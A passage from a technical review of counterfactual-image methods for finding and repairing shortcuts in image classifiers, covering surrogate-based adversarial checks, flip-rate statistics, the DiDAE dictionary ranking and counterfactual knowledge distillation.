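Searching for directions before naming them avoids having to guess the shortcut, but the shortcut can still be lost at the naming stage. Suppose a classifier relies on a faint grain that one hospital's scanner leaves on its X-rays. UMO might find the right direction but would then return the closest word on its list, perhaps "blurry", even if no word fit well. GIFT would miss the grain if the descriptions left it out. In both cases, a person could still look at the edited pictures. A system that starts from words would not make those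 pictures unless someone had thought to include scanner grain.

A word can also be too broad, covering both a darker lung and a darker border when the classifier responds to only one of them. An auditor who starts from words knows what each edit was supposed to change, but the edit may change other things too. When Kazimi's team asked 50 people whether their edits changed only the intended feature, the average rating was about 3.2 out of 5 for both faces and birds.

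*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts text prompts until a diffusion model generates pictures that strongly activate the classifier, and uses a language model to write an explanation. This removes the need for a fixed list of words. However, a picture that strongly activates "collapsed lung" could contain both a collapse and a drain, and would not show which one the classifier relied on.

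### Do people read counterfactuals correctly?

The alternative to automatic naming is to show people the pictures. Sixt and colleagues built their abstract animals to test how well that works. They asked 240 people which of five features a classifier used, and analyzed 192 valid responses. One group saw counterfactual images, another saw highlighted regions that represented concepts inside the network, and a third saw only a grid of 50 ordinary pictures sorted by the classifier's score.

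The counterfactuals came from an invertible network, which can convert a picture into a code and back exactly. The classifier was linear in this code, and the researchers edited every picture along the classifier's weight vector. Participants were in effect interpreting a global direction. A long enough step in that direction was certain to flip every prediction.

| Feature | Counterfactuals | Sorted pictures |
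|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Color | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All features | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was too small to be statistically significant. Counterfactuals did help people notice the color shortcut, but they also led more people to blame the background. (The group that saw highlighted concepts got only 32% right, worse than guessing.)

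Anyone who reads global directions could make a mistake like the one about the background. The edits changed the background by only 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for color and 0.662 for the legs, but 21 participants noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. Sobieski and Biecek's age direction changed an average of 4.5 labeled attributes per face, which gives readers many more chances to make this mistake.

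People also tended to expect a relevant feature to work the same way in every picture. Some dismissed color because they saw both kinds of animal in blue, and most people who reasoned this way missed the shortcut. A reader with the same expectation might dismiss the mustaches in Sobieski and Biecek's age edits because they appeared on only some faces.

Kazimi's team asked 35 people to identify the edited feature in pictures of birds. The participants were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with a heatmap method. But the DiffEx pictures came with the name of the feature and the StylEx pictures had no label, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether people can recognize the edits from the pictures alone.

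The driving classifier is a harder test. Zablocki and colleagues report that 65% of the people who studied its counterfactual images found the left-lane shortcut, whereas people who saw only ordinary pictures and the classifier's answers did not.

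## 2025: telling meaningful flips from adversarial ones

A direction can flip a classifier's answers by adding a pattern that means nothing to people, rather than by changing something they could name. Researchers call such an edit adversarial, and its flip rate can be as high as that of a meaningful edit.

### One pattern that fools a classifier on most pictures

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that searches for a single pattern of pixel changes that would fool a classifier on almost any picture. The algorithm goes through a set of pictures one by one. If the current pattern fails on a picture, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that takes the picture across the decision boundary, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the pattern if it exceeds a size limit.

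The team used 10,000 pictures to build a pattern for each of six networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The patterns changed no pixel by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to about 255, and people could barely see them. On 50,000 other pictures, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the answers, depending on the network.

These patterns have several of the properties that make global directions look convincing. They work on new pictures and take little data to find. A pattern built from only 500 pictures fooled the GoogLeNet network more than 30% of the time. One network can also have many such patterns, and five found for GoogLeNet were almost perpendicular to one another. The variety among Sobieski and Biecek's age directions therefore doesn't prove that they are meaningful. In one experiment, the team fixed the pattern's direction and used the smallest multiple that fooled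 the classifier on each picture, much like a line search.

### Why a generative model helps, and where it fails

Most possible grids of pixels look like static, and researchers call the tiny part that looks realistic the data manifold. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* that changing a generative model's latent code instead of the pixels keeps an edit close to this manifold. A diffusion autoencoder is especially restrictive because, with the noise code fixed, an edit can change only the 512 numbers of the semantic code, so it cannot produce most adversarial pixel patterns.

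But realistic pictures can also be adversarial. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) searched the latent space of generative models and found adversarial examples. On a synthetic dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, these looked like ordinary transformations of the original picture. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks succeed more often near the data manifold than away from it.

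A decoder also adds faint textures to the images it makes, and a direction may strengthen a texture that happens to push the classifier toward the other class. This may have happened when Sobieski and Biecek used a face autoencoder to edit images of banjos and hats.

### Checking a flip on a second classifier

Some adversarial edits work only because of the exact weights that a network ended up with after training. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, tests for this with a surrogate classifier. They train a new network to reproduce the target classifier's outputs, starting from different random weights, and then run it on the edited pictures. The non-adversarial rate is

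NA = (pictures that flip both classifiers) / (pictures that flip the target classifier)

NA ignores every picture that the edit failed to flip. A later paper by Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore also uses the non-adversarial flip rate, which divides by all N pictures:

NAFR = (pictures that flip both classifiers) / N

If both measures count the same edits, NAFR is the flip rate multiplied by NA. Suppose one edit flips 90 of 100 pictures, but only 27 of those also flip the surrogate. Its flip rate is 90%, its NA is 30% and its NAFR is 27%. Another edit flips 60 pictures, and 54 of those also flip the surrogate, so its NA is 90% and its NAFR is 54%. The second edit has a lower flip rate but is twice as likely to flip both classifiers.

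An auditor can run this test on a product whose internals are hidden, because training a surrogate takes only pictures and the product's scores for them. But a failed transfer doesn't always mean the edit was adversarial. If an edit stops just past the target's decision boundary, the prediction of a good surrogate with a slightly different boundary may not flip.

### Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

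The 2025 paper also introduces a method designed to avoid adversarial edits, called Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, or SCE. It makes a separate edit for each picture. Its gradients come from a trained copy of the classifier, so the search uses only the outputs of the original. It works as follows:

1. Train a smoothed copy of the target classifier. The training includes adversarial pictures and blends of two pictures, so that the copy's score changes gradually and has fewer small, misleading dips.
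2. Change the picture in the direction that lowers the smoothed copy's score fastest, passing the gradient through a diffusion model to keep the result realistic.
3. Restore regions that don't need to change, so that the edit stays small and easy to read.
4. Block changes that an earlier counterfactual for the same picture has already used.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the original classifier's answer flips.

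Afterward, SCE clusters the edit vectors from the whole dataset by direction and uses the clusters to rank each picture's counterfactuals. The copy in step 1 guides the search and is separate from the surrogate that measures NA.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME, the method that Weng and colleagues had used on chest drains. Some of the classifiers had planted shortcuts. One smile classifier had learned from faces with a copyright tag that was correlated with smiling. Another classifier judged the brightness of a small square, which was correlated with the brightness of the background. A third looked for tumors in tissue images, with all the tumors coming from one hospital and all the healthy tissue from another. Each cell gives the flip rate, then NA:

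| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99.0%, 98.0% | 100%, 91.0% | 100%, 78.0% | 81.0%, 92.6% |
| Blond hair | 51.0%, 80.4% | 92.0%, 64.1% | 75.0%, 52.3% | 91.0%, 97.8% |
| Smiling, with tag | 34.0%, 55.9% | 88.5%, 12.4% | 57.5%, 14.8% | 94.0%, 100% |
| Smiling, with tag (vision transformer) | 59.0%, 54.6% | 90.0%, 15.6% | 75.0%, 10.7% | 66.5%, 63.9% |
| Gray squares | 3.4%, 100% | 31.9%, 28.4% | 24.0%, 36.7% | 100%, 96.1% |
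| Tumors | 56.5%, 29.2% | 93.0%, 44.6% | 77.5%, 60.0% | 53.0%, 100% |

A high flip rate can be misleading. On the smile classifier with the tag, DiME flipped 88.5% of the predictions, but only 11% of the pictures also flipped the surrogate's prediction. DiME uses a diffusion model to keep its edits realistic, but that didn't prevent this gap.

SCE has the highest NA in four of the six rows. The paper reports five, perhaps because ACE's perfect score on the gray squares comes from flipping only 3.4% of them. Multiplying NA by the share of pictures flipped also changes the ranking for ordinary smiles. SCE flipped both classifiers on 75% of those pictures, the lowest share of the four methods, while ACE flipped both on 97%. SCE may also have an advantage on NA because it searches with one trained copy of the target, so its edits may transfer more easily to another copy.

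The team then removed parts of SCE one at a time and repeated the gray-square test. Diversity here measures how differently two counterfactuals change the same picture. It is 0% if they change the same features in the same way and 100% if their changes are perpendicular.

| Part removed | Flip rate | NA | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 74.8% |
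| Smoothed copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 37.0% |
| Restoring unchanged regions | 100% | 93.6% | 6.5% |
| Blocking earlier changes | 98.0% | 89.0% | 7.4% |

Without the diffusion model, more than half of the flips failed to transfer, which supports the argument for staying near the data manifold. Without the smoothed copy, the search hardly flipped anything, so the 50% NA in that row is based on very few pictures.

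### Patterns that fool both classifiers

A surrogate can detect an edit that exploits one network's weights, but not a meaningless pattern that fools every network trained on the same data. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team found patterns that come close to doing this. Their pattern for the network VGG-19 changed 77.8% of that network's predictions and at least 53.6% of the predictions of each of the five other networks with different designs.

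The figure for the closest of these, VGG-16, was 73.5%. The pattern must therefore have changed both networks' answers on at least 51.3% of the pictures, since 77.8 + 73.5 − 100 = 51.3. If we count any change of answer as a flip and treat VGG-16 as the surrogate, this barely visible pattern would have an NA of at least 66%, higher than SCE's on the vision transformer. A real surrogate learns to imitate the target, so even more of the flips might transfer.

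SCE's own edits are a more recent example. When Bender, Kunz and colleagues tested it on blond hair in 2026, its NA and NAFR were both 96.5%, but in a random sample of its pictures, many flips came from masks and textures that didn't belong on a real face. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern that transfers to every classifier trained on the same data would pass both tests. They give more weight to whether retraining on the edited pictures makes the classifier more accurate.

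### True and false counterfactuals

Even a realistic edit with an obvious meaning can flip a classifier in two different ways. Bender, Anders and colleagues found this while studying rat ovaries. Pathologists distinguish primordial follicles from growing ones by the number of granulosa cell layers, which is one in a primordial follicle and several in a growing one. The team's classifier did well on its test set, but heatmaps of its decisions didn't show it using the cell layers, or show what it used instead.

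In one counterfactual image, a growing follicle lost its extra cell layers, and the classifier changed its label to primordial. The team calls this a true counterfactual because it changed the feature that defines the class. In another, a primordial follicle only got bigger, and the classifier changed its label to growing. This is a false counterfactual because a pathologist would still call the follicle primordial.

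A false counterfactual can be an accurate explanation of the classifier. It is "false" only about the label, and in a search for shortcuts it is the more useful kind. The flip itself doesn't tell the two apart, and neither does the surrogate, which learns the target's shortcuts along with everything else:

| What the edit changes | Target classifier | Surrogate | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
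| The true cause | Flips | Usually flips | Changes |
| Only a shortcut | Flips | Usually flips | Stays the same |
| A pattern specific to the target's weights | Flips | Usually doesn't flip | Stays the same |
| A pattern that fools similar networks | Flips | Usually flips | Stays the same |

The second and fourth rows match in every column. To tell them apart, someone has to look at the pictures and decide whether the edit changed a recognizable feature, such as size.

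Checking the label can distinguish classifiers that have the same flip rate. In the toy example with a lung c and a drain s, each picture where the two agree is moved just past the decision boundary along the steepest direction. For the classifier with the dangerous shortcut, c + 2s, the picture at (1, 1) ends up near (0.4, −0.2). There c is still positive, so the lung is still collapsed and the counterfactual is false. For the sounder classifier, 2c + s, the same picture ends up near (−0.2, 0.4), where the lung is healthy, so the counterfactual is true. Both classifiers have a flip rate of 100%, but the share of true counterfactuals is 0% for the first and 100% for the second.

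The step has to be short because if the edit for c + 2s continues past (0, −1), the lung becomes healthy too, and the false counterfactual turns into a true one. A line search that goes well past the boundary can therefore hide a shortcut.

Bender, Anders and colleagues define feedback accuracy as the share of counterfactuals that a reviewer accepts as true. They use it to choose between versions of a classifier, because ordinary validation images may contain the same shortcut as the training images. The reviewer can be a person who sees each original next to its edited copy. To save time, they also plot the edit vectors in two dimensions, so an expert can reject a cluster of similar edits at once.

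In experiments, the reviewer can be an oracle, a classifier trained on data without the shortcut. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a blond-hair classifier for which some edits meant to change the prediction to "not blond" turned a blond woman into a blond man. An oracle still classifies the edited image as "blond", which marks the counterfactual as false. In a real audit there is usually no oracle, and anyone who had one could use it in place of the faulty classifier.

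### Random directions, new images and subgroups

A claim about a whole dataset needs further checks, such as comparing the direction with random directions of the same length, using the same line search for each. In 512 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of only about 0.035 with the steepest direction, so moving 3 units along it brings a picture about 0.1 units closer to the boundary. If random directions still flip many pictures, the pictures were probably close to the boundary or the classifier is unstable.

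Random edits may hardly alter the picture, so a second comparison should use random edits that change it as visibly as the tested edit does. An edit that flips more answers than these may still not be meaningful, because adversarial patterns can do the same. On the CaffeNet network, the universal adversarial pattern changed 85% of the answers, while random patterns of equal length changed only 10%.

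The test images should also be different from the ones used to find or choose the direction. This is easy for a g-direction, which comes from a single source image. It is harder for h-directions, because the best of many is chosen, and it may have scored well partly by luck. Suppose 15 directions would each flip 80% of all possible images, and an auditor tests each direction on a different set of 128. The highest of the 15 flip rates would average about 86%. Testing the chosen direction on new images removes this bias.

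Flip rates by subgroup can reveal a direction that works only on the majority. Suppose 115 of 128 X-rays show a drain. A direction that fades drains might flip all 115 and none of the other 13, for an overall flip rate of about 90%. Another direction could reach the same rate by flipping about nine in ten X-rays in each group. Only the first result suggests that the classifier relies on drains. The auditor should also separate flips from "yes" to "no" and from "no" to "yes", because a direction may work well only one way.

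These groups are often tiny. Delzer and Bender found that even choosing between models was unreliable when the validation set had very few exceptions to a shortcut. Flip rates estimated from so few images are unreliable too.

### How precise is a flip rate from 128 images?

Sobieski and Biecek used 128 images to compare g-directions from different source images. A flip rate of about 96% means that 123 of the 128 predictions flipped. To see how far chance could have moved this figure, one can calculate a 95% confidence interval with Wilson's formula, which works better near 100% than the usual "plus or minus" formula:

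( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here n = 128, p = 123/128 = 0.961 and z = 1.96. The middle of the interval is 0.976/1.030 = 0.948 and half its width is 0.0368/1.030 = 0.036, so the interval runs from 91.2% to 98.3%. Differences of two or three points between methods tested on this many images could easily be due to chance.

The intervals for small groups are much wider. If none of the 13 X-rays without a drain flipped, the interval would run from 0% to 23%. The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but ten X-rays of one patient provide less information than ten X-rays of different patients.

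Sobieski and Biecek report a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, which measures only the variation between source images. Drawing a new set of 128 test images would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The smaller figure makes sense if they tested all five directions on the same images, and it is a poor guide to how the flip rate would change on other images.

### Which studies ran these checks?

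| Check | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Sobieski and Biecek | Smooth Counterfactual Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | Yes, five other networks | No | Yes |
| Random directions | Yes, on one network | No | No |
| New images | Yes, 50,000 | Yes | Not applicable, since each image gets its own edit |
| Flip rates by subgroup | No, but they traced which classes turned into which | No | No |
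| Confidence interval | No, but 50,000 images make it very narrow | No | No |
| People check the label | No, but the changes are barely visible | No | No, an oracle stands in for the user |

Several other studies ran one or two of these checks. Baia and Cavallaro compared their tags with random changes, and Varshney's team tested its directions on unseen skin photographs. Denton's team counted flips in each direction separately.

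The label check takes the most work. For X-rays, a radiologist would read the originals and edited copies in random order, without knowing which were which or what the classifier had predicted. The panel that reviewed StylEx's medical attributes instead watched each edit and tried to explain the change. Bender, Kunz and colleagues say their evaluation still lacks, among other things, a blinded human study that uses every method's counterfactuals without filtering.

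## 2026: ranking a dictionary of directions by verified flips

Most methods from 2024 and 2025 search for an edit that flips the target classifier's prediction, then try to work out what the edit means. In 2026 a group at the Technical University of Berlin reversed the order by starting with a dictionary, a fixed set of directions in the codes of an existing image model, and testing the directions on the target classifier one at a time. An auditor gets a short list of directions, ranked by how many predictions each flipped, with pairs of pictures showing what changed.

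The system is called DiDAE, for disentangled diffusion autoencoder. Bender and Morik posted a first version in January 2026. Bender, Kunz and colleagues extended it in October and added the ranking.

### A decoder for a frozen encoder

An ordinary diffusion autoencoder trains its encoder and decoder together, so its semantic code is new and nobody knows in advance what its directions mean. DiDAE uses a pretrained encoder, usually CLIP's, and trains only the decoder, which learns to reconstruct an image from its CLIP code of 768 numbers.

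This lets an auditor reuse other people's work. For everyday photographs, a dictionary of CLIP directions is already public, and Bender, Kunz and colleagues have released a trained decoder to go with it, so an auditor with a new classifier for such photographs doesn't have to train a generator. For microscope images of tissue, however, the team had to adapt a decoder and train the dictionary themselves, and chest X-rays would presumably need the same. Edits are also limited to what the frozen encoder captures. If CLIP's code doesn't record the faint grain of a hospital's scanner, for example, editing the code can't add or remove that grain.

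As in other diffusion autoencoders, a second code stores whatever the first one leaves out. The January version used DDIM inversion, which blurs fine detail. The October version mostly uses "edit-friendly" inversion, which makes a separate noisy copy of the picture for every step and stores the noise the decoder needs to get from each copy to the next. Replaying the stored noise with the original CLIP code reproduces the picture exactly, and replaying it with an edited code gives the counterfactual image.

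The stored noise can hold so much of the picture that the edit has little effect on the decoder's output. For everyday photographs, the team therefore used a generator setting that amplifies the effect of the CLIP code. This makes the edits visible, but the size of a visible change then depends partly on that setting.

### Three kinds of dictionary

DiDAE describes a code z as the average code z̄ plus some amount of each atom:

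z ≈ z̄ + c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + …

Each atom v_k is a direction of length one, and the coefficient c_k gives the amount of it in this picture. An edit changes one coefficient from c_k to c′_k and leaves the rest alone:

z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) v_k

Bender, Kunz and colleagues tried three ways of obtaining the atoms:

- **Procrustes** needs labels. Suppose Z is a table of centered codes, with one row per training picture, and S is a table of labels, such as "blond" and "male". The method finds perpendicular atoms Ω whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible, by minimizing ‖ZΩ − S‖². The singular value decomposition ZᵀS = UΣVᵀ gives the answer directly, as Ω = UVᵀ.
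- **SVD**, or singular value decomposition of Z itself, needs no labels. It finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the codes vary along them.
- **A sparse autoencoder** learns more atoms than the code has numbers, on the condition that each picture uses only a few of them. The public dictionary for CLIP has 6,144 atoms.

SVD shows why perpendicular atoms can still be entangled. On synthetic pictures of a small square, one atom controlled the square's brightness and another the background's, but two others each mixed horizontal and vertical position. Bender and Morik point out that the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and so are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). If the squares are spread evenly over the picture, nothing in the data favors the first pair.

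### How far should an edit go?

Bender and Morik's January version chose each edit's length to reverse the classifier's score exactly. It approximated the classifier by a linear score w · z and moved each code z along atom v_k by −2(w · z)/(w · v_k). This step flips the linear score along every atom that isn't perpendicular to w, even if the classifier barely uses that atom.

The toy classifier c + 2s, where c describes the lung and s the drain, gives the picture at (1, 1) a score of 3. Reversing the score to −3 requires moving either s from 1 to −2 or c from 1 to −5, although no lung in the toy dataset has a c below −1. For a classifier that hardly uses drains, such as c + 0.01s, the same rule moves s by 202 units. Since even a barely used feature can reverse the score this way, a flip in this linear approximation doesn't show which feature matters.

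The October version uses the data to limit the step. It records the smallest and largest value of each coefficient across a validation set, and each edit moves the coefficient to one of these bounds. In the toy example the bounds are −1 and 1, so moving s or c to the opposite bound reverses that feature. This test separated the drain from the lung, and DiDAE can run it for any feature that has its own atom.

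The limit is not very strict, because one unusual image can set a bound for the whole dataset. The edited code can also be unusual as a whole even when every coefficient is within its range. For example, if nearly all collapsed lungs in the training data have drains, the decoder has had little training in drawing one without a drain, which is the image an auditor most needs.

Changing one atom at a time also lowers the flip rate. If a classifier weighs both features equally, as c + s does, reversing either one at (1, 1) leaves the score at exactly zero. Bender, Kunz and colleagues describe the same effect on real faces, where changing one cue leaves the other as evidence for the old class, and the result is close to chance. A failed flip therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores the feature.

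### From latent flips to verified flips

Decoding an edit for each of 6,144 atoms on every picture would be slow, so the ranking narrows the field in stages:

1. **Select candidates with a lasso.** Fit a linear formula that predicts the target classifier's margin y (its score for one class minus its score for the other) from the picture's coefficients a. The fit minimizes the average of (β · a + b − y)² plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of β. This penalty sets most of the weights in β to zero, and the atoms with nonzero weights become the candidates.
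2. **Look for latent flips.** For each picture and candidate, calculate whether moving the coefficient to its bound would take the linear formula across the decision boundary. If not, skip that edit.
3. **Look for decoded flips.** Decode the remaining edits and run the real classifier on the pictures. Count those on which its answer changes. (The paper calls these ambient flips.)
4. **Verify them.** Encode each flipped picture again and check that the coefficient moved in the intended direction. If it did, the atom earns a verified flip.

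The atoms are then ranked by verified flips. Auditors often interpret an atom by looking at the pictures that contain the most of it, but this shows only what the atom looks like, not whether a particular classifier uses it.

Each stage can lose a shortcut. When two atoms nearly always occur together, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, so it might keep an atom for surgical clips and drop the one for drains. The number of candidates also depends on λ, which the team chose by trying several values.

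The last check is fairly weak because it tests only whether the coefficient moved the right way. A tiny movement passes, and so does an edit that also changes many other things. An edit that flips the classifier through an unrelated side effect may also pass by chance. A verified flip is therefore good evidence that the real classifier changed its answer in response to the decoded edit, but only modest evidence that the named feature was responsible.

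### A planted water jet

The best test of the ranking used a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. Photographs of fireboats often show them spraying water, and earlier research had identified the water jet as a shortcut for this class. A classifier trained on the original pictures was at least 99.6% accurate, which left nothing to repair, so the team strengthened the shortcut by keeping only the training pictures of fireboats with a jet and lifeboats without one.

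The classifier was a linear layer on top of DINOv3, a different image model from CLIP. The water jet ranked first, with 444 latent flips, of which 109 survived decoding and 92 passed the final check. An atom labeled "hertfordshire" had only four verified flips, but it would have ranked second by latent flips alone, with 309.

These numbers also show that the flip rate alone is a poor guide to shortcuts. Each picture can contribute at most one latent flip per atom, so the ranking must have covered at least 444 pictures, and the water jet's verified flip rate was at most 21%. That is too low to count as a global direction. But the water jet is better evidence of a shortcut than Sobieski and Biecek's age direction, which had a 96% flip rate, because the examples show a jet appearing or vanishing on an otherwise unchanged boat.

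However, the team chose the training pictures using the same dictionary atom that the ranking later recovered. This guaranteed that the dictionary contained a direction for the shortcut, which a real auditor can't count on. Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore describe the result as a check of the ranking, not a discovery.

Two other tests also had known shortcuts. In one, pictures contained several three-digit numbers, and the classifier had to detect 128, with 713 as the shortcut. The atoms for these two numbers ranked highest, and no other atom had any verified flips. In the other, a classifier that distinguished crocodiles from lizards had learned to use the background. Changing one atom within the allowed range often didn't flip the prediction, so the team changed atoms in pairs, lowering one and raising another. The top two pairs changed the animal, and the next three changed its surroundings,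 for example by replacing rocks with grass behind the same lizard.

### Rail tracks and freight cars

For the fourth test, the team again trained a classifier on top of DINOv3, this time using ordinary photographs of freight cars and passenger cars with no planted shortcut. Only four atoms had any verified flips. The top-ranked atom, "bin", changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate feature. Rail tracks ranked second with 40 verified flips, and graffiti ranked third. Neuhaus and colleagues had reported graffiti as a misleading feature for freight cars in 2023, but nobody had reported the tracks.

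An automatic labeling program named the atoms, and the pictures show that several of the names were wrong. The "Bin" atom is unrelated to bins. "Tracks" represents a central view down a line that recedes into the distance, rather than rails anywhere in the picture.

In the picture pairs, many of the track edits recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails to it, and some left no car in the picture. The classifier, which has only two possible answers, labeled these empty tracks as freight cars. This suggests that it associates tracks with freight cars, but it is weaker evidence about how it classifies a photograph with a car in it. The team suspects that everyday photographs form many separate groups, so the decoder has to jump from one to another to flip the answer, but hasn't tested this.

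Ordinary test pictures give little evidence either way. If the classifier takes tracks as a sign of freight cars, it should misclassify passenger cars on tracks. The test set had 17 such pictures, and the classifier got one wrong. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 27% for that error rate, so the shortcut could be almost harmless or quite serious. The classifier also got one of the 28 freight cars with tracks wrong, which the shortcut doesn't explain.

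### Repairing a classifier with its own counterfactuals

If an auditor has correctly identified a shortcut, training the classifier to ignore it should make the classifier more accurate on pictures where the shortcut misleads. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, or CFKD, does this using the false counterfactuals described earlier, in which the classifier's answer changes but the correct label doesn't:

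1. Make counterfactual images that flip the target classifier.
2. Ask a teacher, who can be a person or an oracle classifier, whether each edit changed the true cause.
3. Discard the edits that did.
4. Add the others to the training set with their original labels, and continue training the classifier.

For example, if removing a drain changes the classifier's answer to "healthy", the edited X-ray goes back into the training set labeled "collapsed". Bender, Delzer and colleagues found that this works even when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, because the edits supply them. The teacher's answers are essential, since the classifier's performance fell to chance when the researchers replaced them with random ones.

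DiDAE reduces the work of judging thousands of pictures. Every edit comes from a known atom, so a person can look at one page of examples per atom and label the whole atom. With five atoms, ten classifiers and 200 edits per atom, this takes five decisions instead of 10,000.

The team measures the repair with average group accuracy. They divide the test pictures into four groups, according to the label and whether the shortcut feature is present, and average the four accuracies. A classifier that relies only on drains scores 50%, however rare the exceptions are. Gain is the share of the remaining error that the repair removes:

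Gain = 100 × (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100 − accuracy before)

| Classifier examined by ranking | Average group accuracy before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Number 128, with 713 as the shortcut | 74%, 87% | 48.7 |
| Crocodile or lizard | 57%, 64% | 16.3 |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | 95.5%, 98.1% | 58.4 |
| Freight or passenger car | 96.4%, 97.2% | 21.6 |

The fireboat result is convincing because accuracy improved mostly on pictures without a water jet, where a classifier that relies on the jet would be expected to make more errors. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on those pictures, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with a jet.

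The freight car result is much weaker. The test set has only 28 freight cars on tracks, so classifying one more of them correctly would raise the average group accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, more than the reported improvement of 0.8. The Gain of 21.6 could therefore reflect a change in very few pictures.

The labels for these two classifiers were not independent either. The first author decided which atoms were shortcuts by looking at the picture pairs, presumably knowing which shortcut the team had planted. Someone who didn't know might have judged "tracks" differently, especially in the pictures where the car had disappeared.

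### Flip rate and Gain can disagree

Bender, Kunz and colleagues also compared DiDAE with methods that make a separate search for each picture, including Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). The classifiers had learned planted shortcuts: the background in the pictures of squares, sex in a blond-hair task, and the hospital in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. Each cell gives the share of pictures that flipped both the target and a surrogate classifier, then the Gain:

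| Task | Plain diffusion autoencoder | SCE | DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 0.0%, 0.0 | 92.1%, 90.6 | 81.9%, 77.0 |
| Blond hair | 53.6%, 5.0 | 96.5%, 23.4 | 58.9%, 35.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 41.8%, 12.5 | 43.0%, 22.2 | 58.3%, 35.0 |

On blond hair, the plain autoencoder and DiDAE flipped nearly the same share of pictures, but DiDAE's Gain was seven times as large. SCE flipped far more pictures than DiDAE but had a smaller Gain. This is probably because CFKD needs edits that change only the shortcut. If an edit turns a blond woman into a dark-haired man, the correct label has changed too, so the teacher discards the picture.

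DiDAE is also much faster than SCE. It made about 48 counterfactuals per second on the squares, compared with 0.02 for SCE, and was about 17 times faster on tissue images.

The comparison on blond hair favors DiDAE, though, because its dictionary had just two atoms, which the team had fitted to the labels "blond" and "male". DiDAE therefore started with the shortcut as one of its two directions, while SCE had to find it. On the squares, the team trained the encoder to predict the brightness of the square and the background. Camelyon17 is a fairer test because its dictionary came from a sparse autoencoder trained without labels. DiDAE did best there too, but its Gain varied by 10 points between training runs, and SCE had only one run.

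The Gain of 35.5 also depended on an oracle that judged every edited picture separately. When people labeled whole atoms instead, the Gain in a comparable run fell from 32.7 to 20.9, below SCE's 23.4. Labeling whole atoms caused no drop on the squares, because the atoms there separated the features more cleanly.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues give Gain more weight than any other measure because it uses real test pictures and they expect a meaningless edit to teach the classifier nothing. But Gain can be erratic. DiME's Gain on the squares was 0 in the January paper. In the October paper it was 69.1, even though DiME flipped both classifiers on only 8% of the pictures. The team acknowledges that a few reasonable edits may be enough to repair a classifier on simple data. Gains from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a high Gain doesn't prove that most of the edits were good explanations.

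### Why not just delete the direction?

An auditor who knows the direction v of a shortcut can remove it by projection, which replaces each centered code z with z − (v · z)v. This sets the amount of atom v to zero in every picture, so a linear classifier trained on the new codes can't use that atom.

Projection was considerably less effective. For linear classifiers that read the frozen code directly, its Gain was 53.4 on the squares and 22.6 on blond hair, compared with 84.7 and 70.6 for CFKD. Bender, Kunz and colleagues think this is because large image models store the same information in several directions. If CLIP records a person's sex in two perpendicular directions and the auditor removes one, the retrained classifier can use the other. A counterfactual image avoids this problem because changing the picture, for example to show a blond man, changes the code along both directions.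 Training on that image with the label "blond" then makes the classifier ignore both. Bender and Morik add that projection can delete part of the true cause if the cause and the shortcut overlap.

When several atoms share a shortcut, this affects detection as well as repair. Editing one atom may not flip the classifier, so each may rank low even though the classifier relies heavily on the shortcut.

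### How well does the repair hold up?

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repair methods in their 2026 reproducibility study. Each classifier had at most about 1,200 training pictures, usually 800, and in most cases only eight of those represented each rare combination of label and shortcut. CFKD used edits from SCE, not DiDAE, and an oracle as its teacher. The other methods received the correct label for the shortcut in every picture:

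- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- Group DRO trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it gets wrong.
- P-ClArC projects the shortcut's direction out of one of the classifier's layers.
- RR-ClArC penalizes the classifier for responding to that direction.

These are some of the average group accuracies. In the "even" versions, the shortcut misleads equally often for both labels. In the "uneven" versions, only one combination of label and shortcut is rare.

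| Task | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, even | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Blond hair, even | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond hair, uneven | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
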